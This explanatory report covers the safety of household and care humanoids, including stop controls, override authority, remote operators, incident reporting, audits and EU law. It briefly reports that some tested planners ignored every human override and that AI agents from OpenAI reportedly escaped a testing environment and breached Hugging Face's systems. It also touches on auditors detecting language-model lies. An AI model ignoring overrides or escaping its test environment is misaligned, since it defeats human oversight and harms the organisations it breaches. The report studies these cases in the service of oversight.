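A light, soft body makes a robot's fall less dangerous. 1X lists a head injury criterion below 250 for NEO. This score estimates how badly an impact would injure someone's head, and US car safety rules allow up to 570 for a dummy the size of a three-year-old. 1X's specification doesn't give the speed or height of the impact behind its score. Padding also doesn't prevent burns from spilled hot tea. Fortune (2026) notes that NEO sometimes falls over, so it can fall without anyone touching a switch.

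One of the three main alternatives to cutting the power is a controlled crouch, a category 1 stop in which the robot lowers itself until it can rest on the floor and then switches off. The final position is very stable, but the crouch may take two or three seconds and needs clear floor. In the lounge, it would also lower the mug to the height of the four-year-old boy's face just as he arrived.

If the robot holds still instead, it stops walking, keeps the mug level and continues to balance. This is the best response to the boy, although the earlier calculation showed that the robot can barely stop in time even if it brakes hard. However, a child who runs into the robot's legs may still knock it over, and holding still does not qualify as an emergency stop because the power stays on.

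Putting the load down first removes the scald hazard, which makes any later stop safer. But it takes several seconds and needs a table within reach, so it cannot protect a boy who is one second away. The robot should put the load down once he has passed.

The humanoid's stop button should therefore make the robot hold still with the mug level, wait until nobody is close, put the mug on the nearest table, and only then crouch and switch off. If a hand is trapped, the arm should instead go limp while the legs stay powered.

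This sequence should run on a controller separate from the learned model. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, two of the four planners ignored every human override, so a stop command that has to pass through a planner may never reach the legs. If the balance controller itself has failed, there may be no safe way to stop, and the only protection left is for the robot to be light and soft and for people not to be standing next to it.

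### Stop controls that a resident can use

The person nearest the robot is often the resident, who may be unable to use an ordinary stop control. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that speech recognition still performs worse on older people's voices in noisy homes, especially when the speech is hesitant or monotone. They recommend short, unambiguous words such as "stop", with a fallback such as a tablet. They also recommend that robots ask for confirmation before safety-critical actions, such as calling an ambulance. Stop commands should be exempt, because the robot would keep moving while it waited for an answer.

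A maker can use a small detector that runs on the robot and listens only for "stop" and similar sounds. The detector can be very sensitive if the robot responds by holding still, because a false alarm, such as someone shouting "stop" on television, would then delay a task like bringing tea by only a few seconds. Cutting the power in response to a false alarm would be dangerous.

A resident who has lost her voice can use gestures to signal to a robot. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues suggest a small set of signals, including an open hand for "stop", and advise that in cluttered rooms the robot respond only after a pose has been held for about a second. That delay avoids false alarms, but it would use up all the time available before the boy reached the mug.

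The stop button should be large enough for someone with a weak grip to press with a palm or forearm. A button on the robot's chest is hard to reach from an armchair, and pressing it means approaching a moving machine, so the resident also needs one on a pendant or the arm of the chair. If a wireless pendant's battery runs out, the robot should slow down and alert someone. A resident with poor hearing may miss a spoken warning, so the robot should also use lights to signal that it is about to move.

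Dementia is harder to design for. The resident may forget the pendant, or press it because she wants company. The robot should also stop when she pushes it away, raises her arms or cries out. The maker should still treat her ability to stop the robot as an extra safeguard, and never rely on it to make the risk acceptable.

### Who may override whom

Suppose the resident asks for tea, her daughter tells the robot to wait, and a remote operator starts walking it towards the kitchen. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, propose a design framework for humanoids and argue that its users should ask under whose authority a robot acts, as well as whether it can act safely. For a tea-carrying robot, a sensible rule is that stopping it requires less authority than starting it:

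- **Anyone in the room can stop it**, including the boy. He may do it for fun, but this costs little.
- **Restarting it takes someone responsible who can see the room**, such as the care worker, or a capable resident in her own home.
- **Loosening a safety limit takes someone with responsibility for the risk**, such as the care home's manager, and the robot should log the change.
- **A remote operator can always stop the robot**, but cannot cancel a stop made by someone in the room.

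This rule would need to change for a robot that physically supports people. If a visitor shouts "stop" while the robot is helping a resident to stand, it must keep supporting her.

The rule also doesn't resolve conflicts between the resident and the staff. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that older people often put independence and dignity ahead of removing every risk, while care staff emphasise safety and families sometimes want more monitoring than the resident does. For example, a care worker may have good reasons to ban hot drinks during visiting hours, but the resident is an adult and wants her tea. The robot could offer her lukewarm tea instead. If no compromise is possible, the care home should settle the question in the resident's care plan, because a robot is poorly equipped to judge during an errand whether she understands the risk.

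### What a remote operator sees and controls

When nobody suitable is in the room to oversee a robot, its maker may provide a remote operator. At 1X, for example, employees guide the NEO robot through unfamiliar chores, wearing virtual-reality headsets and seeing through its cameras. Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere with a phone app and a headset.

1X's NEO robot currently relies heavily on remote human operators. Bernt Børnich, the company's chief executive, concedes that they will do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, it performed none of its tasks autonomously, Fortune notes. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO in October as working under an operator in a headset.

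The owner of a NEO, 1X's home robot, decides when an operator may take over. 1X also promises to blur the faces of people who do not want to appear on video, and to let owners mark rooms, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, that the robot cannot enter under remote control. According to 1X, rings of light on NEO's head show its status, such as battery level. A maker should give visitors, who cannot see the owner's app, a clear signal whenever an operator is connected.

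These settings protect privacy but can make oversight worse. An operator who sees a blurred face may miss that a resident is in pain or that a child has a pill in his mouth. If the bedroom is off limits, the operator cannot send the robot to check on someone who has fallen there. But an operator with a clear view can learn a lot about a household, for instance from bank letters on the kitchen table. Børnich presents the choice as a sliding scale, on which NEO works better the more data the owner shares, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. For a frail resident, one compromise would be to blur faces during chores, remove the blur in an emergency, and log each removal.

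1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to "personal, domestic use only", so a care home would need a different agreement. Buyers also consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) when they pre-order, but it covers the company's website and mentions neither the robot's cameras nor its operators. Buyers later accept separate terms of sale, which would be the natural place to state what an operator may see and keep.

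Remote operators do not relieve the owner of responsibility. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* quotes 1X's instruction to "remain attentive during operation", especially around children, vulnerable people and pets. The article notes that 1X's launch video shows owners leaving the house while NEO cleans. Owners can check the camera view on their phones, but they cannot be usefully attentive while out shopping.

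### Delays and lost connections

Even over a good connection, a remote operator cannot make the robot brake before the boy reaches the mug. If the video takes 0.15 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react, and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to return, one second passes before the robot begins to brake. The robot's own safety functions must therefore stay active during remote operation, and the operator should have no way to switch them off.

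If the connection fails, the robot must not keep following the last command. NEO's listed walking speed is 1.4 metres a second, so in two seconds it would travel 2.8 metres with nobody in control. As a common precaution, the operator's system sends a short signal many times a second. If the robot receives nothing for, say, 0.3 seconds, it stops and holds still. At its walking speed, NEO would travel 42 centimetres before it started to brake.

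A robot that loses contact with its remote operator may be standing in a doorway with a hot mug, and the connection may be down for an hour. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that core functions keep working without a network and that the system clearly indicate which services are unavailable. At a minimum, the robot must be able to put the mug down, move out of the way and tell the people nearby that remote help is unavailable, all without a server. A maker should test this by disconnecting the robot in the middle of many different tasks, since an operator may have started a movement that the robot cannot finish on its own.

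### How many robots one operator can help

Suppose each robot calls for help once an hour on average and each call takes three minutes. Fourteen robots then need 42 minutes of help an hour, so one operator is busy 70% of the time. This sounds comfortable, but calls arrive at random and some take longer than others, so they pile up. In the simplest model of a queue with one server, the average wait is

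W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ) = 3 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 7 minutes

where *s* is the average length of a call and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. In this model, 63% of calls wait more than a minute and about a quarter wait more than ten. The sample safety case for the humanoid allowed only 10% of calls to go unanswered after a minute.

The formula somewhat overestimates the wait because it uses a constant call rate. A waiting robot does not call again, so the rate falls as more robots wait. Correcting for this lowers the average wait to about four minutes, which is still a long time for a resident whose robot is blocking the bathroom door.

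Sharing operators helps far more. If ten operators together look after 140 robots, each is still busy 70% of the time, but the average wait falls to about 13 seconds, and only 8% of calls wait more than a minute. A new call waits only if all ten operators are busy. A large maker can therefore offer much faster help than a small one with the same number of robots per operator.

The advantage disappears when many robots need help at the same time. If breakfast raises the demand from 3 to 4.5 minutes per robot each hour, the 140 robots need 630 minutes of help an hour, but the operators can provide only 600, so the queue grows for as long as the peak lasts. A faulty update could cause the same overload at any hour. The maker needs spare operators for such peaks, and robots must be able to wait safely until someone is free.

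The three-minute figure is itself an assumption. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that trials in homes have no standard way of reporting how often robots need remote support. Before relying on remote help, a care home should ask the maker how often the robot needs it and how long the slowest responses take.

Remote help suits problems that do not get worse while the robot waits. An operator can identify the right mug, free a robot stuck behind a walking frame, notice that a resident who asked for tea already has a full cup, or phone the care worker about a spill. But remote help cannot prevent a collision with a running child, catch a falling robot or stop a resident from grabbing a hot mug. It can help with some medication problems. An operator can check a label if the robot holds the pills until someone answers, but once the robot has left them beside the wrong cup, even a 13-second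 wait may be too long.

The Robot Report has published a case for going further, with fleets of humanoids in homes and eldercare facilities, each controlled by its own operator miles away. A person would control every movement, and there would be no queue. The delay would remain, and there would need to be as many operators as robots at work.

### Trusting the robot too much

People may fail to intervene even when they have time. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) set off a fire alarm and filled a corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed a robot's directions, although half of them had just seen it navigate badly. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

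*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in a house where a robot made unusual requests, such as asking people to pour orange juice into a plant pot. Participants rated the robot as less trustworthy when it had made obvious mistakes, but the mistakes made little difference to whether they did what it asked. A visitor might likewise take a mug from the humanoid without checking how hot the mug is.

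Both experiments involved a single short encounter. A care worker who has watched the robot drop things for six months may instead trust it too little and switch it off. Visitors are more like the participants because they usually see the robot only briefly, and a humanoid's appearance may add to their excessive trust. Liu and colleagues argue that human-like looks and movements lead people to expect understanding and social skills that the robot may not have.

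Another failure is approval by habit, in which the person is formally in control but no longer thinks about the decision. The best evidence comes from hospital software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of alerts. The habit forms because many alerts are irrelevant, so dismissing them is often reasonable.

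People who oversee a robot could get used to approving its requests without checking them. If a night worker receives 40 approval requests a shift and one in 2,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one will come up about every 50 shifts. By then the worker will have pressed "yes" about 2,000 times without consequences. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be aware of this tendency to over-rely on a machine, which the Act calls automation bias, but awareness alone is a weak safeguard after so many harmless requests.

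Makers can improve oversight by having robots request approval only for unusual actions and state what is unusual, which gives the worker a reason to think. For example, "Mrs Berg already has a full cup. Bring another?" is a better question than "Proceed with task?" If nobody answers, the robot should choose the safer option.

Watching a screen has a similar weakness. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour. A remote operator who watches a reliable robot for a whole shift has much the same job, and staying alert gets harder as the robot improves because there is less to notice.

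### Limits set in advance

These weaknesses support the view that limits set in advance may protect people better than live supervision. According to Road to VR, Børnich says that NEO already cannot pick up hot, very heavy or sharp things. A humanoid with that limit would not have been carrying hot tea in the lounge when the boy ran out, so nobody would have needed to react within a second.

A narrower limit could protect children almost as well. Suppose the humanoid makes twelve hot-drink trips spread evenly over ten hours, and children visit only during two of those hours. A ban during visiting hours cancels two or three trips a day and removes nearly all the risk that the robot scalds a visiting child. A live supervisor would have to watch all twelve trips and would still react too slowly to prevent a scald. The ban also takes no staff time once someone has set it.

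But limits also have weaknesses. A rule against hot objects works only if the robot can tell that a mug is hot. A ban during visiting hours fails if a grandson arrives outside those hours, and it does not protect the resident from scalds the rest of the day. Limits can also make the robot less useful. If it never brings hot drinks, the resident may try to carry the kettle herself. Nobody can write a limit for every hazard that depends on context, such as a neighbour's pills in an unmarked cup. For ambiguous cases, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that the robot defer to a person when its confidence is low, which requires someone to be available.

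Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly in a care home. Limits seem better for hazards that can injure someone within a few seconds, including heat, speed, force and falls, because a person may not have time to step in. People are more useful for problems that allow a minute's thought and for setting the limits, which need regular review. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe a three-month study of Pepper, a social robot, in a British care home. Pepper's success depended on how easily staff could adapt its activities, and unreliability and lack of time were obstacles. Staff who need an engineer to change a limit will probably work around it, for example by putting the mug on the robot's tray themselves. A manager can check whether the limits still suit residents by reviewing each month which requests the robot refused and which limits staff switched off.

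## Incident investigation and independent audits

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing a martial arts routine at an amusement park in Urumqi, north-western China, kicked a young boy in the stomach. A video of the kick spread around the world, but nobody seems to have published an explanation for it.

### What is known about the kick

East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* describes footage in which the robot throws a few punches, turns in a circle and lifts its leg into the boy. 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek)'s *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reports that there were no solid barriers and that many children were watching from close by. Two days later, TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reported that the parents had gone to the police and that the boy had no serious injuries.

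The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists the robot as "likely" a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree and the cause as not established. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports the parents' complaint that staff were controlling the robot, but RT is a Russian state outlet and the claim needs confirmation. Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026) describes such shows as programmed routines and reports that the boy leaned in close. Both accounts may be right, since an operator can start a programmed kick by pressing a button.

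A subheading in Prada (2026), *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, says engineers call the robot's behaviour "as intended", but the article names no engineer. The phrase could still be literally true. If the routine included a spinning kick and the robot could not detect people, it may have hit the boy while performing the routine exactly as its programmers intended.

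Even the force of the kick is unclear. Lim puts it at about 100 newtons, while Prada cites a torque of over 100 newton-metres for the G1's joints. Torque measures how strongly a joint can turn, and the force of a kick also depends on the speed and weight of the leg. Someone may have mistaken one figure for the other.

In *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, a post on the blog of KU Leuven's law and technology centre CiTiP, Nisevic and Ge (2026) object that the public debate went straight to who should pay. They would first ask why the robot was able to hurt a child, including whether it perceived its surroundings well enough, whether its safety limits were set properly, and whether anyone was really in control. Investigators could answer most of these questions with the right records.

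| Question | Public evidence | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the kick? | Parents' reported complaint about staff | Time-stamped operator commands and control mode |
| Could the robot detect the boy? | None | Sensor log and list of active functions |
| Did its settings permit a hard kick near people? | The kick itself | Speed and force limits, motor data |
| Did the boy move in, or did the robot move towards him? | Video, and Lim's account | Robot's position log, matched to the video |
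| Had anyone assessed the show's risks? | No solid barriers | Risk assessment and operator's training record |

An event recorder could supply the first four. The last is paperwork, and an investigator would need the authority to demand it.

### When a family asks for the log

An earlier case suggests families may not get such records. In November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, central China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit. She lost four teeth. Her mother watched the museum's surveillance footage and told 紫牛新闻 that the robot took two steps forward, raised its leg and turned while her daughter stood still (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026). She also said she had repeatedly asked for the operating log, the operator's training records and an investigation report, and received none of them.

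The museum said that the operator, who worked for a contractor, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot by mistake. These could be two different errors. A barrier would help if he gave the right command too close to the children, but the controls may need a guard against slips if he gave the wrong command. The operating log could show which command he gave. The parties settled in August 2026 on undisclosed terms, and the museum's robot shows continue, according to the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) report *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026).

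In the 第一财经 (Yicai) article *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), the lawyer Luo Sikai compares robot injuries with car crashes. After a crash, Chinese traffic police issue a finding that divides responsibility. After a robot injury, there is often no credible third party to do this, so the victim has to go to court. A body like the traffic police would help families get compensation, but safety also requires separate inquiries aimed at preventing further accidents. Aviation accident investigators work this way under international rules, looking for causes and leaving blame to others. People are more likely to admit mistakes to an investigator who is not deciding who pays.

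### Staging an accident to practise the inquiry

RoboTIPS, a five-year British project, set out to design the ethical black box for social robots and test it in mock investigations. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) bases its plan on a scenario by Winfield, in which an elderly woman lives alone with an assistance robot. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor with bruises on her legs while the robot wanders aimlessly. The robot has not called for help.

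The researchers planned the exercise as follows:

1. They act out the accident in a test flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, with an actor as an 85-year-old resident, so that the recorder produces realistic data.
2. A volunteer playing the neighbour arrives without knowing that there has been an accident, followed by a healthcare professional playing a paramedic. Both can talk freely with the woman before she leaves for hospital. They then write statements, and the team photographs the scene.
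3. Outside specialists in accident investigation, care robots and supported housing or healthcare receive the statements and the recorder's data.
4. The specialists have one day to work out what happened and why. The researchers film them to see how they use the evidence.

In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues add that the mock inquiry should produce recommendations, as a real one would. They also insist that investigators should not take the robot's own account at face value. Both papers predate the trials, so they cannot show whether investigators reach better conclusions with both data and testimony than with either alone.

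The scenario shows why an investigator would want both. The bruises are consistent with the robot knocking the woman over, but also with it bumping into her after she fell, and the neighbour arrived too late to see which happened. If the recorder shows a collision at 14:32:10 and a floor sensor in the flat registers a fall one second later, the robot probably caused the fall. If the sensor registered the fall at 14:05 instead, the robot did not cause it, and investigators should ask why it failed to call for help for 27 minutes.

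Testimony can fill gaps in the data. The neighbour might remember the woman complaining that the robot kept getting under her feet, which no sensor would record. But the specialists get written statements only from the neighbour and the paramedic, so the woman's account reaches them second-hand. The protocol also doesn't mention the maker's update history or complaints about other robots of the same model. After the near miss in the lounge, the care worker should write down the resident's words straight away, before she forgets.

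A useful inquiry ends with a recommendation that someone can carry out and others can check. In the lounge case, it might recommend that the maker have the robot slow down before it reaches the sofa and test the change with a moving dummy. Telling staff to take more care would not be useful, because the only care worker was in another room.

### Deciding what to report

An inquiry into one accident helps other households only if they hear about it. In March 2026, after the kick in Xiangyang and before the one in Urumqi, a humanoid's leg hit a boy during a martial arts show in a shopping centre in Linyi. Staff had put up a safety line and given repeated warnings, but the boy crossed the line. According to Yicai, someone from the rental company told reporters that the robot could not promptly stop a move once it had received the command. If one organisation had received reports of the Xiangyang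 and Linyi cases, it could have warned operators before the Urumqi show that a robot may be unable to stop mid-kick.

A reporting scheme must first define which events are reportable. Injuries that require treatment are an obvious choice, but near misses need a threshold. A useful one comes from medical device rules in the United States, which require makers to report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Under that test, a robot's maker would have to report a spill of hot tea beside a running child even if it hurt no one, but not a dropped spoon.

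The number of reports depends heavily on the reporting threshold. If each of 10,000 robots has twenty events a day that trigger a recording, and the maker reports them all, the scheme receives 200,000 reports a day. If the maker has to report only hard stops while carrying a hot drink, and these occur 100 times per million operating hours, a fleet that works 80,000 hours a day produces eight reports a day, which is few enough for people to read. For the other events, monthly totals would be enough to reveal a trend.

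A narrow definition of an incident can miss serious warnings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. California's law did not require a report of the incident because it defines critical incidents around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Similarly, if a robot leaves pills beside the wrong cup and a care worker notices in time, nobody is injured, but the maker and other care homes should still know about it.

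### Who receives reports, and who is protected

In US aviation, pilots and crew can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Reports on medical devices go directly to the device regulator, mostly from manufacturers, though hospitals and nursing homes also have to report deaths and serious injuries. That system collects reports from many sources but gives an individual nurse less reason to admit a mistake.

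A scheme for care robots could combine mandatory and confidential reporting. The maker would have to report serious events, while care workers, residents and relatives could report in confidence to a body that neither employs them nor sells robots. Suppose a night worker took the lid off a resident's mug because the resident could not drink through it. If she expects a reprimand, she may not report it, and the maker may never learn that its lid is badly designed. Protection for people who report should cover honest mistakes but not abuse or concealing an injury. The family should be told about any injury, whether or not the protection applies.

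Pilots also have a reason to report, because they have a licence to protect. Families have no such incentive and may not even recognise a near miss, so reporting has to be very easy. For example, the button that saves the robot's video buffer could also offer to send a short report.

### The collections that exist now

Today's public incident collections rely largely on news coverage. The AI Incident Database groups press reports by event, and its entry on Urumqi links to five reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor with AI-generated summaries. One entry, *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), describes robots that lost control, hit barriers and in one case broke at the waist.

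Such collections help identify hazards that designers overlooked, but they are much less useful for estimating how common those hazards are, because they do not count operating hours and they favour events that someone filmed. The Xiangyang kick happened in November 2025 but did not attract wide attention until August 2026, after nine months of negotiation, and the press might never report a scald in a private kitchen.

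Luo says that insurers have almost no past claims from which to price cover for robots, and that makers may be unwilling to share their data. Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want incident reporting for robots in public places such as shopping centres and schools. Home robots would need a different arrangement, because a home has no venue manager to file the report.

### Auditing a hospital's cleaning robots

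An audit systematically checks a product, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. Unlike an inquiry, it can take place before anyone is hurt. *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) presents an audit framework for robots that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. The framework was applied to robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals.

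Auditing a robot in a ventilation duct presents some of the same difficulties as auditing one in a lounge, despite the different settings. Nobody can read the learned policy line by line, and several organisations share responsibility for the robot. The auditors also had to consider the AI Act, the EU's Machinery Regulation and rules specific to the setting.

Lucaj and colleagues translated legal duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into concrete criteria across the robot's life. This step matters because an auditor cannot pass or fail a robot on a phrase like "effective human oversight". For the tea-carrying humanoid, the same approach might produce criteria like these:

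| Duty | Possible criterion | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The robot slows before every place on its route where a child could be hidden | Physical trials with a child-sized dummy |
| Human oversight | Any worker on the rota can stop the robot and make the mug safe | Unannounced drill on a night shift |
| Monitoring after sale | Reports of spills reach an engineer who can change the robot | Follow ten past reports from the care home to the maker's response |

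The second check could fail even if the stop button works, for instance because an agency worker has never been shown where the button is. This is a good reason to audit the care home as well as the robot.

Lucaj and colleagues found that audits help both compliance and the system itself when they start early in development. But they judged existing audit methods insufficient for robots. Most come from software and supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and an auditor can test it on examples it has not seen. A robot's actions change what it encounters next, so a fixed set of examples covers its behaviour poorly.

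### Why simulated evidence was a problem

Reinforcement learning may take millions of attempts, so engineers usually run most of them in simulation. Lucaj and colleagues warn that evidence of compliance from simulation does not guarantee safety in the real world. If the maker trains and tests the policy in the same simulator, the test can miss errors that the simulator introduced during training. For example, if simulated tea sloshes less than real tea, the humanoid may learn to brake too sharply and still pass every simulated test.

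An auditor can check the simulator against a smaller number of physical trials. Suppose three million simulated trips give a spill rate of one in 1,000. The auditor then runs 300 trips with a real robot and a real mug, and sees three spills. If the simulated rate were right, the chance of three or more spills would be only about 0.4%, so the simulated rate is almost certainly too low, and running more simulated trips would not correct it.

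Finding no spills in physical tests is less informative. If the auditor sees none in 300 trips, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the spill rate, ten times the simulated rate, so the trips cannot confirm that the simulator is right. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding dangerous situations to test physically.

### Looking beyond the model

A robot can fail as a whole even when every part passes its tests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Only four (6.9%) covered robots, and nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. The search ended in late 2024, so the review missed newer work such as the hospital audit.

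Some of the audits were also narrower than they appeared. Davis and colleagues cite one that was presented as an assessment of systems for detecting skin cancer but measured only the accuracy of the models. An equivalent audit of the humanoid would test how well its vision model recognises children and then declare the robot safe around them. The robot could still be unsafe if its planner did not use the vision model's output, even if the model recognised the boy perfectly.

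The aerospace industry has audited how systems fit together since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues identify three conditions that these audits depend on: independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the possible fault. The last condition means that a fault involving the whole robot requires a test of the whole robot. Such audits can still fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an update to the control software that had not been adequately reviewed.

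Medical device makers also audit their suppliers. A robot maker that buys its planner from another company could do the same if its contract allows it. Davis and colleagues mention an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca in which dependence on outside suppliers of data and models limited what the auditors could examine.

### How much access an auditor needs

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. To test whether the humanoid stops for a child, an auditor needs the robot, a dummy and a realistic room, but not the model's weights. To confirm that customers have the version that passed, the auditor can compare software fingerprints on robots already in use. Judging simulated evidence requires the simulator and its settings. Finding out whether the model reacts to the child or only slows near sofas may require replays with edited images, and perhaps access to the model's internal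 activity.

Goyal and colleagues measured how such resources affect an audit. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access to the model under test, their data and their computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than access when the auditors estimated whether simple classifiers treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input. Some internal access was important for detecting lies by language models, but further access added little.

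In some cases, an auditor could therefore make up for limited access with more data or computing power. The experiments involved no robots, and physical tests are much slower than queries to a classifier. Still, a robot maker could do much the same as substituting a response by showing the auditor a clip from an easier test. An auditor who suspects this should ask for the original logs and run the test again.

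Restrictive terms can make an outside investigation much less useful. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Under similar terms, investigators of a robot incident might be able to examine the robot's arm but not the planner that directed it.

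### Who counts as independent

The documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed often did not make clear who the auditor was. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and about two-thirds described several parties sharing the work. Developers often have to take part because they know the system, but they should not decide whether it passes.

A commercial testing company is separate from the maker but may want the maker to hire it again. Auditors who work inside the maker can see more but are less independent. University researchers may be more independent, unless the maker funds their laboratory or lends them robots. An insurer could lose money if the robot is dangerous, but it may care more about expensive claims than about a resident's distress.

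The advice to start early creates another conflict, because an auditor who helps design the humanoid's braking tests in the first year will later have to judge their own work. A maker can avoid this by using one firm for advice and another for the final audit. It would also help if a public body or an association of care homes chose the second firm, even if the maker paid. The auditor should also choose the test rooms and be free to publish the results if the robot fails.

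### Trade secrets and cost

AI companies often resist giving auditors access because of trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues accept that the concern has some basis, since query access alone can help someone copy a model or extract its training data. A robot maker could add that its logs contain video from people's homes.

These are good reasons to control access, but not to refuse it. An auditor can inspect the weights on the maker's own computers without taking a copy, and actors in a test flat can stand in for residents. Physical trials reveal little that a competitor could not learn by buying the robot. If the maker refuses access to internals, the auditor can ask for more test time and list the unanswered questions in the report. A care home could then decide whether to buy on those terms.

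Cost is a more serious objection for small makers. If a full audit costs $300,000, it adds $30 to the cost of each robot for a maker that sells 10,000, but $3,000 for one that sells 100, which is 15% of the price of a $20,000 robot. A full audit of every monthly update would cost $3.6 million a year.

Lucaj and colleagues present their framework partly as practical help for organisations with few resources. A robot maker can also reduce the cost of an audit by limiting what it asks the auditor to approve. If the robot carries no hot drinks or medication, the auditor can skip the most demanding trials. For later updates, the auditor can approve a change plan once and then check a sample of the results. A company with a hundred robots could begin with care homes that have similar layouts, and pay for tests in other kinds of buildings when it has customers there.

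## What European Union law requires

In the European Union, a robot's legal classification determines whether its maker has to pay for an outside assessment. Many of the duties to keep logs, provide human oversight and report accidents also depend on this classification. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers AI systems of every kind and attaches its heaviest duties to high-risk ones. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers the safety of machines. Both apply directly in every member state.

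### Three versions of the humanoid

Under the AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products under one of the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if that law requires an independent body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a machine as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that has a drive system and is joined for a specific application. A humanoid sold for housework appears to fit this definition. The regulation requires outside assessment for only six categories of product, two of which concern safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If the humanoid relies on a learned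 detector to slow down near people, the detector probably needs outside assessment and counts as high-risk AI.

If every safety function follows fixed rules and uses conventional sensors, the humanoid is probably not high-risk, even though a learned model decides how to carry the tea. That model could still count as a safety component, because its failure would endanger people, but the law would not require an outside assessment. Makers therefore have a reason to keep safety functions separate from the learned model, which is good engineering. The drawback is that the high-risk rules then don't cover the model that proposed walking on towards the boy.

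The Machinery Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term could be read narrowly to cover only networks that keep learning after sale, or broadly to cover any safety function that came from training. The European Commission is writing guidelines on classification under the AI Act, and CMS expected the final version by the end of 2026.

The Machinery Regulation might not cover a home humanoid. It excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" if they fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, and it does not define "appliance". 1X sells NEO for domestic use only, and NEO has Wi-Fi, so 1X could argue that it is a household appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner. The regulation's logging rules would then not apply. NEO would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act either, since an outside assessment that concerns only risks such as radio interference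 no longer counts toward that classification. 1X would have a much weaker argument for calling the same hardware a household appliance if it were sold to care homes.

A humanoid is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The Medical Devices Regulation (2017/745) then governs it, and machinery rules apply only where that regulation leaves gaps. Devices range from class I (lowest risk) to class III (highest risk). A robot that monitors a patient's breathing would usually be in class IIa or higher, where an independent body must assess it, so its AI can count as high-risk under the AI Act. A robot that only lifts patients might be in class I, like a powered hoist, and its maker could generally assess it alone.

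A humanoid that reads emotions from faces or voices contains high-risk AI under Annex III, whichever product law covers the rest of it. A care home that uses one must tell people that it reads emotions. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. A care home could therefore use the robot to notice that a resident is frightened, but not to check a night worker's mood. Detecting pain or tiredness does not count as emotion recognition, because the Act treats these as physical states.

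### The AI Act's duties as a chain

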